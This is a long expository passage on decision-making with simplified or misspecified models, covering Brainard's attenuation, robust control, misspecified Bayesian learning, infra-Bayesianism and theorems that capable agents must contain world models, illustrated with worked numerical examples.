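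The learning agents that Arumugam and colleagues describe don't need a true model of the world, because they compress their current beliefs instead, and they can revise the compression as they learn. But to compute it, they still draw many possible environments from those beliefs and evaluate every action in each one. This may take more effort than the simpler decision rule saves.

Gradual learning can also get stuck. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, points out that an agent can't use information it doesn't attend to, and has no reason to attend to information it doesn't use. For example, a commuter who never checks the traffic reports has no plans that depend on them, so they see no benefit in checking. Checking the reports without changing the plans wouldn't help, nor would making plans that depend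 on unread reports, but doing both might.

### Which costs count

A theorist with enough freedom to choose which mental limits to assume could make almost any behaviour look optimal. The cognitive scientists Bates, Sims (not the economist) and Jacobs (2020) object that the resource-rational approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so researchers in different areas often assume limits that have nothing in common. Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, adds that psychologists have been slow to discover the mind's real limits because even the simplest behaviour involves most of the mind.

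Lieder and Griffiths answer that resource rationality is a method, not a finished theory. Researchers assume some limits, work out the best strategy under them, compare it with behaviour and revise the assumptions. But the critics object to revising the limits until the model fits. The approach is more convincing when researchers fix their assumptions first and then predict something new. In their main tests, Ho and colleagues set the penalty for representing each obstacle at one step before collecting the data. Lai and Gershman fitted one set of parameters to each person for all three tasks and found that average policy complexity was about the same in the three control conditions.

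The approach can also make wrong predictions. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people judged which way dots were moving and could earn more by answering quickly. Participants collected more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy allows. A theorist could explain this by adding a penalty for being wrong, but would then need separate evidence for that penalty.

It is also unclear whether the brain's capacity is limited in bits. The link between policy complexity and response time suggests that bits matter, and *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a 2024 study of mice, connects policy complexity to dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from rewards. But Lai and Gershman cite evidence that people sometimes prefer more complex policies, for instance in games with no explicit reward, where such policies give them more control.

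Policy complexity also doesn't measure the effort of planning. Two people who always take the same routes through Ho's mazes have the same policy complexity, even if one considers two obstacles in each maze and the other considers all seven. Lai and Gershman distinguish the bits in a policy from the number of operations needed to work it out. The number of obstacles considered is a crude measure of those operations, but unlike policy complexity, it differs between the two people.

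## A central bank that knows its model is wrong

A central bank sets interest rates for an economy of millions of people using a model with perhaps a few dozen equations. The maze researchers could calculate how much worse people did by ignoring an obstacle, because they could see every obstacle. The bank can't make the same calculation, because nobody knows exactly what its equations leave out. Its model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the possibilities it allows for. The bank still has to choose a rate, and economists disagree about whether doubts about the model should make it more cautious or less.

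### Doubt about how strongly a policy works

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy will work. Suppose a bank wants to change inflation by 1 percentage point, and a policy setting of x changes it by kx. The effect k averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared miss is then

E[(kx − 1)²] = (x − 1)² + 0.25x².

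The first term comes from missing the target on average, and the second from the policy's unpredictable strength, which matters more the more strongly the bank acts. The best setting is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Aiming a little short reduces the expected squared miss from 0.25 to 0.20. Shocks unrelated to the policy's strength don't change the best setting, because they add the same amount to the expected squared miss at every setting.

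Central bankers often cite this result. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, described it as advice to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". The Banque de France quotes the Fed's Jerome Powell comparing this approach to starting with a smaller dose of an unfamiliar medicine.

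Blinder also admitted that the result is not robust. If the policy tends to have a stronger effect when other shocks push inflation the opposite way, a larger setting partly cancels those shocks. With a covariance of −0.4 between the shocks and k, the best setting in this example is 1.4/1.25 = 1.12, so the bank should do more than it would under certainty.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Brainard's policymaker knows the average and spread of k. A real bank has to learn such things, and the standard method is Bayesian updating, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new data under that hypothesis. If one hypothesis is true, its probability normally approaches 1. But *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that if none is true, the probabilities may never converge.

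Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. Starting from even odds, they are therefore

3^(heads − tails).

The difference between heads and tails keeps returning to zero, but its typical size grows as the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses it is about 10, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 96% chance that the observer favours one of the two hypotheses by more than 700 to 1, even though both are equally wrong and the favourite will keep changing forever.

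*Embedded Agency* explains that a Bayesian's predictions still can't be much worse in total than those of any hypothesis with a reasonable starting probability. In the coin example, the observer's total log score is never more than one bit worse than that of the better hypothesis. But if both hypotheses are bad, the observer's predictions can be bad too. *Embedded Agency* also warns that without a true hypothesis, estimates of averages can be arbitrarily wrong and inferences about causes can fail.

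A wrong assumption about noise can worsen a learner's predictions even when its hypotheses include the right relationship between the variables. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data in which an outcome depended on four out of 50 variables. Half the data points were exactly zero, with no noise, and the rest were noisy. Their Bayesian learner, which assumed equal noise everywhere, gave too much probability to models with many variables, and its squared error over the first 100 points was about three times the best possible. A plausible explanation is that these models all agree at the zero points and disagree elsewhere, so averaging them imitates noise that varies from point to point, which no single model in the set allows.

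Their remedy is to take the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data and raise it to a power η, called the learning rate, before updating. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Their SafeBayes method chooses η by checking how well individual hypotheses, drawn according to their current probabilities, would have predicted each new point. In the experiments, it did much better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong, and was usually only slightly worse when it was right. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose a particularly nasty example, and that it is unclear how often real data cause such failures.

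A lower learning rate would only make the coin observer's odds change more slowly. With η = 0.4, a lead of ten heads gives odds of 81 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, but the odds still wander. Adding the missing hypothesis would help more, if the observer knew what it was.

### Good fit, bad decisions

Even if the probabilities do settle on the hypothesis that fits best, the bank may still make bad decisions. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives the example of a gambler who can bet 1 at even odds on either side of a coin, or not bet. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the gambler considers only 90% and 40%. 40% is closer to the truth by the measure that governs Bayesian learning, so the gambler ends up always betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss, whereas not betting would lose nothing.

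Acting on a wrong model also changes what the agent observes next, which can prevent its beliefs from settling. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) studied agents that choose one of two models at random, using the probabilities they currently assign to each, and act as though it were true. When both models are wrong, these agents may settle on one of them or keep changing policy forever, even with unlimited data.

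### An adversary who pays for each distortion

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a different approach, robust control, from engineering. The bank keeps one approximate model, q, and imagines an adversary who replaces it with a less favourable one, p. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) use relative entropy to limit how far p can depart from q. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is R(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measured in nats.

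If u is the payoff from a policy, the bank gives the policy the value

V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λR(p‖q) },

and chooses the policy with the highest V. The adversary wants to lower the average payoff but must pay λ for each unit of relative entropy. A small λ makes distortion cheap and so represents serious doubt about the model.

At the adversary's best choice, moving a little probability from one outcome to another no longer helps. The quantity u + λ ln(p/q) must therefore be the same for every outcome, which gives

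p = q e^(−u/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary thus makes bad outcomes exponentially more likely. Putting this back into the formula for V leaves

V = −λ ln E_q[e^(−u/λ)],

so the bank can calculate the value using only its own model.

Suppose that, according to the model, a bold policy has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2, while a cautious policy always gains 0.5:

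| Price of distortion, λ | Adversary's probability of the loss | Value of the bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 69% | −0.07 |

The bank prefers the cautious policy once λ falls below about 2.7. A bank that fully trusted its model but was sufficiently averse to risk would make the same choices, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a cautious bank distrusts its model or is averse to risk.

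The bank also needs a way to choose λ. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, suggest using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician would misidentify which of two models produced the data. The bank would then take seriously only distortions that it could easily have missed in its own records.

For example, suppose that the distorted model only shifts the average of a quarterly shock to inflation, and that the bank has 25 years of data. A statistician would choose the wrong model 10% of the time if the shift were about a quarter of the shock's standard deviation. A bank that adopts 10% as its standard would set λ so that the adversary's best distortion is about that large. With a century of data, the shift would be about an eighth of the standard deviation. The choice of 10% is still a matter of judgement, and past data can't show how far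 the economy might depart from the model in future.

### Why a robust bank may act more boldly

Worst-case reasoning might be expected to make a bank more timid than Brainard's. Whether it does depends on what the adversary can change. Suppose the effect k in Brainard's problem is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the same average and standard deviation as before:

| Setting | Squared miss if k = 0.5 | Squared miss if k = 1.5 | Average | Worst case |
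|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

A setting of 0.8 gives the best average result, but a bank that wants the best worst case would choose 1.0, because a lower setting does too little if the policy turns out to be weak. With λ = 1, the robust setting is about 0.84.

However, if k follows a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, the robust setting with λ = 1 is 0.78, which is more cautious than Brainard's. The adversary can now make extreme values of k more likely, and a higher setting increases the damage they do. Two models that would lead Brainard's policymaker to the same decision can therefore lead a robust policymaker to be more cautious than Brainard's in one case and less cautious in the other.

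Uncertainty about how long inflation will last is usually a reason to raise rates more. Suppose inflation is 1 point above target and next quarter it will be ρ − x points above, where x is the rate rise and ρ is the share of the gap that would persist if the bank did nothing. The bank wants to minimise next quarter's squared inflation gap plus x², a penalty for raising rates. If ρ is 0.5, the best rate rise is 0.25. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.5, the rise that works best on average is still 0.25, because raising rates doesn't increase the uncertainty. But the best response to the worst case, in which 80% of the gap persists, is 0.4.

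Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, reach a similar conclusion with a much fuller model of the euro area. Policymakers who are very unsure how wages, profits and prices will behave should raise rates earlier than if they fully understood these processes, as insurance against persistent inflation. There is also some evidence that central banks already behave robustly. Jiao, Na and Singh (2026) fitted a model to Mexican policy from 1998 to 2007 in which the central bank distrusts its own account of what the public expects. The estimates implied substantial concern for robustness, and the model predicted actual policy much better than one in which everyone had rational expectations.

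### Several models, none of them trusted

Most central banks use more than one model. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish between structured models, which have an economic or scientific rationale, and unstructured ones, which are there only to represent possible errors. If Q is the bank's set of structured models, it should value a policy at

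V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

The adversary can choose any distribution, but incurs a penalty based on that distribution's distance from the nearest structured model. This is equivalent to computing the exponential formula for each model in Q and taking the lowest value.

Raising λ to infinity confines the adversary to the structured models. The bank then maximises its worst expected payoff within that set, a rule known as max-min. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, among the criteria they consider, max-min is the only one that is neutral about misspecification, even though it may look like the most cautious response to a doubtful model. A neutral bank chooses a policy whenever that policy has the highest expected payoff under every model in the set. In the example above, the bold policy has the higher expected payoff under the single model, so a neutral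 bank would choose it, whereas a bank with λ = 1 would not.

To justify the formula, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from two rankings of policies. The first places one policy above another only if there is a convincing case for it under every structured model, even allowing for errors, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second describes the bank's actual choices and must rank every pair. It must agree with the first wherever the first ranks a pair, and it must place a certain outcome above an uncertain one unless the first places the uncertain one higher. Together with some technical conditions, these requirements lead to a formula of the same form, with a general measure of distance in place of relative entropy.

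The theorem doesn't show that relative entropy is the right measure, nor does it give a value for λ. It also assumes caution by requiring the preference for certain outcomes, so anyone who thinks worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic can reject that requirement without disputing the mathematics.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A fixed λ is hard to defend because it makes the bank equally fearful however well its model performs. Suppose Lanzani's gambler now considers only the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 40% of the time. If λ is below about 2.5, the gambler refuses to bet on tails. This is wise if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but if the hypothesis is right, the gambler misses an average gain of 0.2 per toss.

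Lanzani makes the level of concern depend on the evidence. In his rule, 1/λ is proportional to how much better an unrestricted model would have fitted the record, per observation. If the true figure is 40%, this gap shrinks to zero and the gambler learns to bet. If it is 60%, the gap stays at about 0.08 in natural units, and a suitable constant of proportionality keeps the gambler from betting. Lanzani proves that an agent using such a rule can earn at least roughly the safe payoff when the models are wrong, and roughly the best payoff when one of them is right. Rules that always react much more or much less strongly to poor fit lose one of these guarantees in some problems. The proof requires that a single model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes many problems in which agents have to experiment.

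When an agent's concern that its model is wrong depends on how well the model fits, its policy can also cycle. In one of Lanzani's examples, a central bank doesn't realise that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy its model fits well, so the bank becomes less concerned and more aggressive. The model then fits badly, and the bank returns to a more conservative policy. This pattern resembles the monetary policy cycles that Sargent and others have documented, but the example is too simple to show that those cycles had this cause.

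More concern about the model being wrong does not always lead to better decisions. Lanzani also describes a buyer who bids too little because he overlooks that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices. Doubt about the model can lead him to bid even less, because a bid of zero has a certain outcome.

### Testing a policy in many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making. Analysts propose a policy and simulate it in many possible futures, rather than beginning with one best model or one set of probabilities. They look for a simple description of the futures in which the policy fails, then revise it and repeat the process.

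The Colorado River Basin study, which the US Bureau of Reclamation published in 2012, used this approach for a river that supplies seven states. The analysts combined different assumptions about streamflow, demand and reservoir operation into thousands of simulated futures. They found that failures depended largely on the river's long-run average flow and the severity of its worst droughts. Planners could then separate measures useful in most futures from those that could wait until the river showed signs of decline.

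In Brainard's problem, the bank could use this method to find settings that keep the squared miss below 0.3 whether k is 0.5 or 1.5. Of the three settings in the table, only 1.0 passes. If the limit were 0.2, none would pass, and the bank should then look for another instrument or plan to adjust its policy as the effects appear. Economists already search similarly for interest-rate rules that work tolerably well in many different models. *Monetary policy rules model uncertainty meets design limits* uses this approach to choose rules that reduce the fluctuations policymakers most want to limit.

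However, the number of futures in which a policy fails is not a probability. Analysts who include twice as many dry futures will count more failures without having learned anything about the climate. The method is more useful for finding where a policy is weak than for deciding how much to spend on protecting it.

### Hypotheses that leave most things open

An agent much smaller than its world can't store a complete true hypothesis, but it might be able to store an incomplete one. This is the idea behind infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real distribution is in the set. The agent judges a policy by the lowest expected reward it gets under any distribution in the set.

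For the fair coin, a suitable hypothesis is that the probability of heads on each toss is between 25% and 75%. This is true, so the agent doesn't have to waver between two false beliefs. It also doesn't guarantee a profit from an even-money bet on either heads or tails, so the agent declines to bet.

A hypothesis can be much less specific than this. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) includes a type with one recommended action for each situation. Its only prediction is that, after this action, the immediate reward plus a score for the next situation will average at least a certain amount. It makes no prediction about any other action. A bank might know that a particular interest-rate rule keeps inflation below 4% on average, without knowing how firms set prices or what would happen under another rule.

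The theory also has to prevent the agent from abandoning its plans. An agent that discards what it has ruled out and then looks for the new worst case may reject a plan that was best at the start. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of the reward the plan would have earned if the observations had been different.

With enough experience, an infra-Bayesian agent can earn nearly the highest reward that any true hypothesis in its collection guarantees. That may be far less than an agent with a complete model could earn. For example, a hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. Researchers have only recently begun to test such agents, for example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

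### Does the error just move elsewhere?

Critics can object that all these methods replace a doubtful model with a doubtful assumption. Max-min over a list of models relies on the list, scenario analysis can miss futures that nobody thought to simulate, and an infra-Bayesian agent needs at least one set that contains the truth. Less obviously, the adversary in robust control can never introduce an outcome that q rules out, because relative entropy is infinite if p gives that outcome any probability. If the bank's model treats a banking crisis as impossible, the robust policy offers no protection against one, however small λ is.

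The objection is right that no method protects against every error, but the replacement assumptions are often weaker than the original one. The bank is more likely to be right that a policy's effect lies between 0.5 and 1.5 than that it is exactly 1. It gives up some performance by planning for the wider range, and if that range grows to include zero or negative effects, the worst case may no longer justify acting at all. The bank therefore still needs evidence about which errors are plausible. Similarly, adding noise to a weather model helps only if the noise resembles the model's actual errors.

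## What a successful agent cannot leave out

Most of the theory so far deals with detail an agent can do without. Some researchers instead assume that an agent performs well and work out what it must have stored. The earliest result was weaker than it sounded, but recent theorems set limits on how simple a capable agent's model can be.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that acts on a system, where the outcome depends on both the action and the system's state. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, so the best regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

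Suppose a heating controller sometimes warms a room to 20°C on cold days and sometimes leaves it at 10°C. It could lower the entropy of the room's temperature by more often producing whichever of the two temperatures is already more common overall, so it can't be one of the best controllers. A best controller might still choose at random between two settings that lead to the same temperature, but this doesn't lower the entropy. The simplest best controller always uses one of those settings, so it is a table with one action for each kind of weather.

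Conant and Ashby call such a table a model because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. But every entry in the table may be the same. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C whatever the weather, the best controller does nothing, so even an inert object would satisfy the theorem. A controller that always kept the room at 50°C would also satisfy it, because its outcomes are perfectly predictable. In the proof, the regulator can also respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer or predict anything.

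Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called these unnecessarily complex. They still concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, which doesn't follow. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth says their title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes similar complaints about loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that are partly random.

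Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that researchers in artificial life have built many apparent counterexamples, systems that perform tasks with no evident model. The paper proves a broader theorem, in which an observer can interpret a successful agent as updating beliefs about its environment. But on this account the observer imposes the model from outside, and it may be trivial. This deals with the counterexamples, but it means that we can still infer little about what is inside an agent from its success at one task.

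Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding an information bottleneck, which can force the best and smallest regulator to build an internal model. An agent that must compress its observations before it learns which task it will face can't just store an action, because different tasks call for different actions. The later theorems also depend on variety in the tasks.

### Models that give the same values

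An agent that plans needs its model only to work out how good its options are. If it takes action a in state s, the value of doing so is

R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where R is the immediate reward, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V(s′) is the reward the agent expects to collect from there on. Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined value equivalence in 2020. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions V, if they always give the same result when we average this formula over the actions a policy might take.

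A value-equivalent model can be wrong about where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability, and the agent expects a future reward of 10 from A, 0 from B and 5 from a third place, C. A model in which the action always leads to C gives the action the same value, 5, and supports the same decisions. But if the agent's goal changes so that C becomes worthless while A and B keep their rewards, the model gives the action a value of 0 when its true value is still 5.

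Each value function the agent might need adds one equation that the transition probabilities must satisfy. With n possible next states, those probabilities contain n − 1 independent numbers. So if two models agree on immediate rewards, n − 1 suitably different value functions are enough to ensure that they also agree on the probabilities of an action's next states. Grimm and colleagues proved that when a model must work for every policy and every value function, only the true model qualifies.

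Designers of learning agents also simplify by merging states, which they call state abstraction. An agent loses nothing by merging two states if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading from either one to each group of merged states. This condition is lumpability with actions and rewards added. Value equivalence is more permissive because it also allows a model to be wrong about which group comes next, as long as it gets the values right.

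### The cheapest adequate model

Even a value-equivalent model may be too large for an agent to learn. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) therefore allows approximate equivalence and uses rate-distortion theory to find the model that takes the fewest bits. It measures distortion as the square of the largest difference between the values given by the true model and the simplified one, over all states and all the policies and value functions under consideration.

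Before each attempt at a task, the agent uses its current beliefs about the environment to compute the adequate compression that keeps the least information. It then draws one possible environment from those beliefs, simplifies it using that compression, and follows the best policy for the simplified environment. Afterwards it updates its beliefs about the full environment. The regret formula for learning a deliberately simple model, given earlier for planning, applies to a version of this method in which the designer chooses the tolerable error.

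Designers more often know how much an agent can store. For an agent that can acquire and retain only R bits, Arumugam and Van Roy turn the formula round. Over K attempts of H steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, the expected regret is at most

√(ΓKR) + 2KH√D(R).

D(R) is the smallest average distortion possible with R bits, and Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret the agent incurs for each bit it learns. As in the earlier formula, the first term is the temporary loss from learning and the second is the permanent loss from using a simplified model. If each attempt lasts 10 steps and √D(R) is 0.05, the agent may keep losing up to 1 of a possible 10 on every attempt. More capacity reduces the permanent loss but gives the agent more to learn, which increases the temporary loss.

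The guarantee depends on a constant Γ that holds for every attempt, but Arumugam and Van Roy leave it to future work to prove that such a constant exists. The capacity limit also applies only to the simplified model. The agent computes that model from its beliefs, which could take far more than R bits to store.

Their main example is an environment made of N smaller ones running side by side, where the nth can give a reward of at most 1/n per step. A standard learner tries to master all of them, whereas theirs would concentrate on the first few and treat the rest as negligible. But 1/n falls slowly, so the rest can matter more than the example suggests. With 1,000 parts, the first ten would supply only 39% of the total reward if every part gave its maximum. If the limits were 1/n² instead, they would supply 94%. How much an agent can ignore therefore depends on how quickly the importance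 of further details falls.

Arumugam and Van Roy also prove that narrowing the set of policies or value functions never increases the number of bits needed. For an agent that needs only the value of the best policy, in an environment with finitely many states, the regret bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of states rather than with the number itself.

### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

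These results show how little detail an agent might need. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world.

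In this setting, the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability possible.

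To find the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, an investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The agent must take action a in state s a total of n times, returning to s each time, and s′ must follow either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes, and its actions show which. The investigator then repeats the test with different values of r.

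Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten trials. The chance that s′ follows at most twice is 38%, so a perfect agent bets on more than two. The chance that it follows at most three times is 65%, so at r = 3 the agent switches to betting on at most three. A switch at 3 out of 10 implies a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 trials, a switch at 30 narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. The investigator can estimate the probability this way without seeing the agent's internal workings or watching what the action does.

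An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but it can't be far out without failing too often. If p is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))].

For p = 0.3, this gives:

| Goal depth | Largest error if the agent does at least 90% as well as possible | Largest error if it does at least 10% as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
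| 101 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.020 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it keeps the same success rate on long enough goals. But the limit on the model's error is loose for rare events. If an agent achieves 90% of the best performance on goals of depth 101, its model's error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 could be nearly 0.005, so the agent might treat that transition as impossible.

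Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. An agent that wants to be in a certain state at the next step has to know which action is most likely to take it there, but not how likely. Its policy can therefore be perfect and still reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely at every depth, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the accuracy of the recovered model. Yet the model's average error was low, and fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. The theorem assumes that an agent does reasonably well on every goal, but the method seems to need less than that, at least in a world this small.

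Richens and colleagues say that the model is in the agent's policy and that the agent might not use it to plan. An enormous table of what to do for every goal would pass the test, because it would contain all the information in a world model without simulating anything. The result shows that an agent cannot succeed without this information, which is a weaker claim than saying that every general agent imagines the future before it acts.

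The recovered model may also be too weak for an agent whose environment changes. If a state consists of two quantities that change together, the transition probabilities generally don't determine whether one causes the other. An agent in a fixed world can pursue any goal without knowing this. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in how the world works.

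### Average performance and hidden states

Real agents usually do well on average but badly on some tasks, often act partly at random, and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to random policies and partly hidden environments. The extended theorem requires success at fewer goals, and it shows that an agent can't avoid learning its environment by acting randomly.

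Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance and reduces prediction to bets. The agent must say whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability p, let m be the distance between p and one half. An agent that bets the wrong way with probability w falls short of the best possible success rate by the fraction

w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

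For an event with an 80% chance, m is 0.3 and the shortfall is 0.75w, so an agent with a 10% shortfall bets the wrong way about 13% of the time. For an event with a 51% chance, an agent that always bets the wrong way falls short by only 4%. To perform well, an agent must therefore get the clear cases right, but its performance shows little about what it knows of near toss-ups.

When the agent can see every state, Nayebi recovers an approximate transition model from such bets, but the guarantee is weaker than the one for worst-case performance. As goals get longer, the upper bound on the average error falls only to about the agent's average shortfall. An agent that falls 2% short on average could have an average error of about 0.02 in its transition probabilities, however long its goals.

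If some of the state is hidden, the agent must rely on memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory merges them must choose its bets with the same probabilities after both, so it wins 50% of the time on average instead of the achievable 80%, a relative shortfall (regret) of 37.5%. An agent with low average regret therefore cannot often merge histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Belief states were already known to be enough for acting well when some of the state is hidden, and this result shows that an agent must keep at least some of the distinctions they contain.

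Simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the same bets are always best. To recover the probabilities, an investigator has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that falls short of optimal performance by δ on average, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent, but a 1% shortfall raises that limit to 0.15.

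### Two environments that look alike

An agent may also have to find out which of several environments it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider two environments that lead an agent to the same place but require different actions there. The agent can't see which environment it is in, and its action depends only on its memory and its goal. To do well in both, it must usually arrive with a different memory in each.

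They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of memory states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let ρ be the probability of reaching the place, t the step at which the agent gets there, γ the discount factor, g the value lost by a wrong action there, and ε the agent's total shortfall from the best possible value. The chance of a wrong action at that place is at most

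η = ε/(ργ^t g),

because more frequent mistakes would by themselves cost more than ε. The memory distributions must differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are the values of η in the two environments.

Suppose the agent always reaches the place at step 1 in both environments, with a discount factor of 0.8, a value gap of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.1. Then η is 0.1/(1 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.25, in each. The agent takes the action that is right in environment 1 at least 75% of the time there, and at most 25% of the time in environment 2. Only its memory can explain this difference, so the memory distributions differ by at least 0.5.

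If the two environments were equally common, someone who could read the agent's memory could then name the correct one at least 75% of the time. By the coin-toss formula, the memory must hold at least 0.19 bits of information about which environment the agent is in. The requirement weakens if the decision comes later, because discounting makes later mistakes matter less. At step 4, the memory distributions need to differ by only 0.02, and from step 5 onward the theorem sets no minimum.

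Yamin and colleagues illustrated this in a gridworld with a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent has to reach the end of the upper or the lower arm, and in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without warning. They trained each type of agent eight times:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers a window of three recent steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network that sees states | 75% |
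| Recurrent network that sees states and its own actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told which controls apply | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told which controls apply | 78% |

An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always pressing the same button at the fork. The trained one did worse because the two sets of controls trained it toward opposite actions, and it often wavered until time ran out. Missing information probably contributed little to the recurrent networks' failures, since a recurrent network that received information about which controls applied did no better.

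The researchers then tried to predict the controls from each agent's internal state. When the agents first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than chance. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the predictions were 97–100% accurate for agents with memory and 50% accurate for the agent without memory. These results support the general idea but don't test the bound. The corridor gives no clue about the controls, so no agent can be near-optimal in both environments on its first visit to the fork, and an agent that already knew the controls would have no reason to return.

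A further theorem shows that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of many small test goals, each of which depends only on the next state, then one can decode approximate local transition probabilities from it. In the gridworld, a decoder trained on the memory of the recurrent network that saw only states cut the error in predicting the next position at the fork from 46% to 17%. The agent with a three-step window was more successful at the task, but a decoder trained on its memory cut the error only from 47% to 33%. Success at this task was therefore a poor guide to how much of the world one could decode from an agent's memory.

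### Why narrow goals permit small models

The two groups of theorems are compatible because they assume different goals. In a fully visible world of 20 states and five actions, an agent that only has to reach one destination can store the best action for each state, which takes about 46 bits. A full set of transition probabilities for the same world contains 1,900 independent numbers. Storing them to the nearest hundredth could take more than 12,000 bits, though far fewer if most transitions are impossible. An agent that succeeded at long goals of every kind would have to contain most of the information in those numbers.

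Between these extremes, the model has to grow as the goals become more varied. Each new value function can rule out false models that the old ones allowed, as changing the value of place C did. Nayebi makes the same point about memory, where no theorem can show that an agent must keep a distinction its tasks never test.

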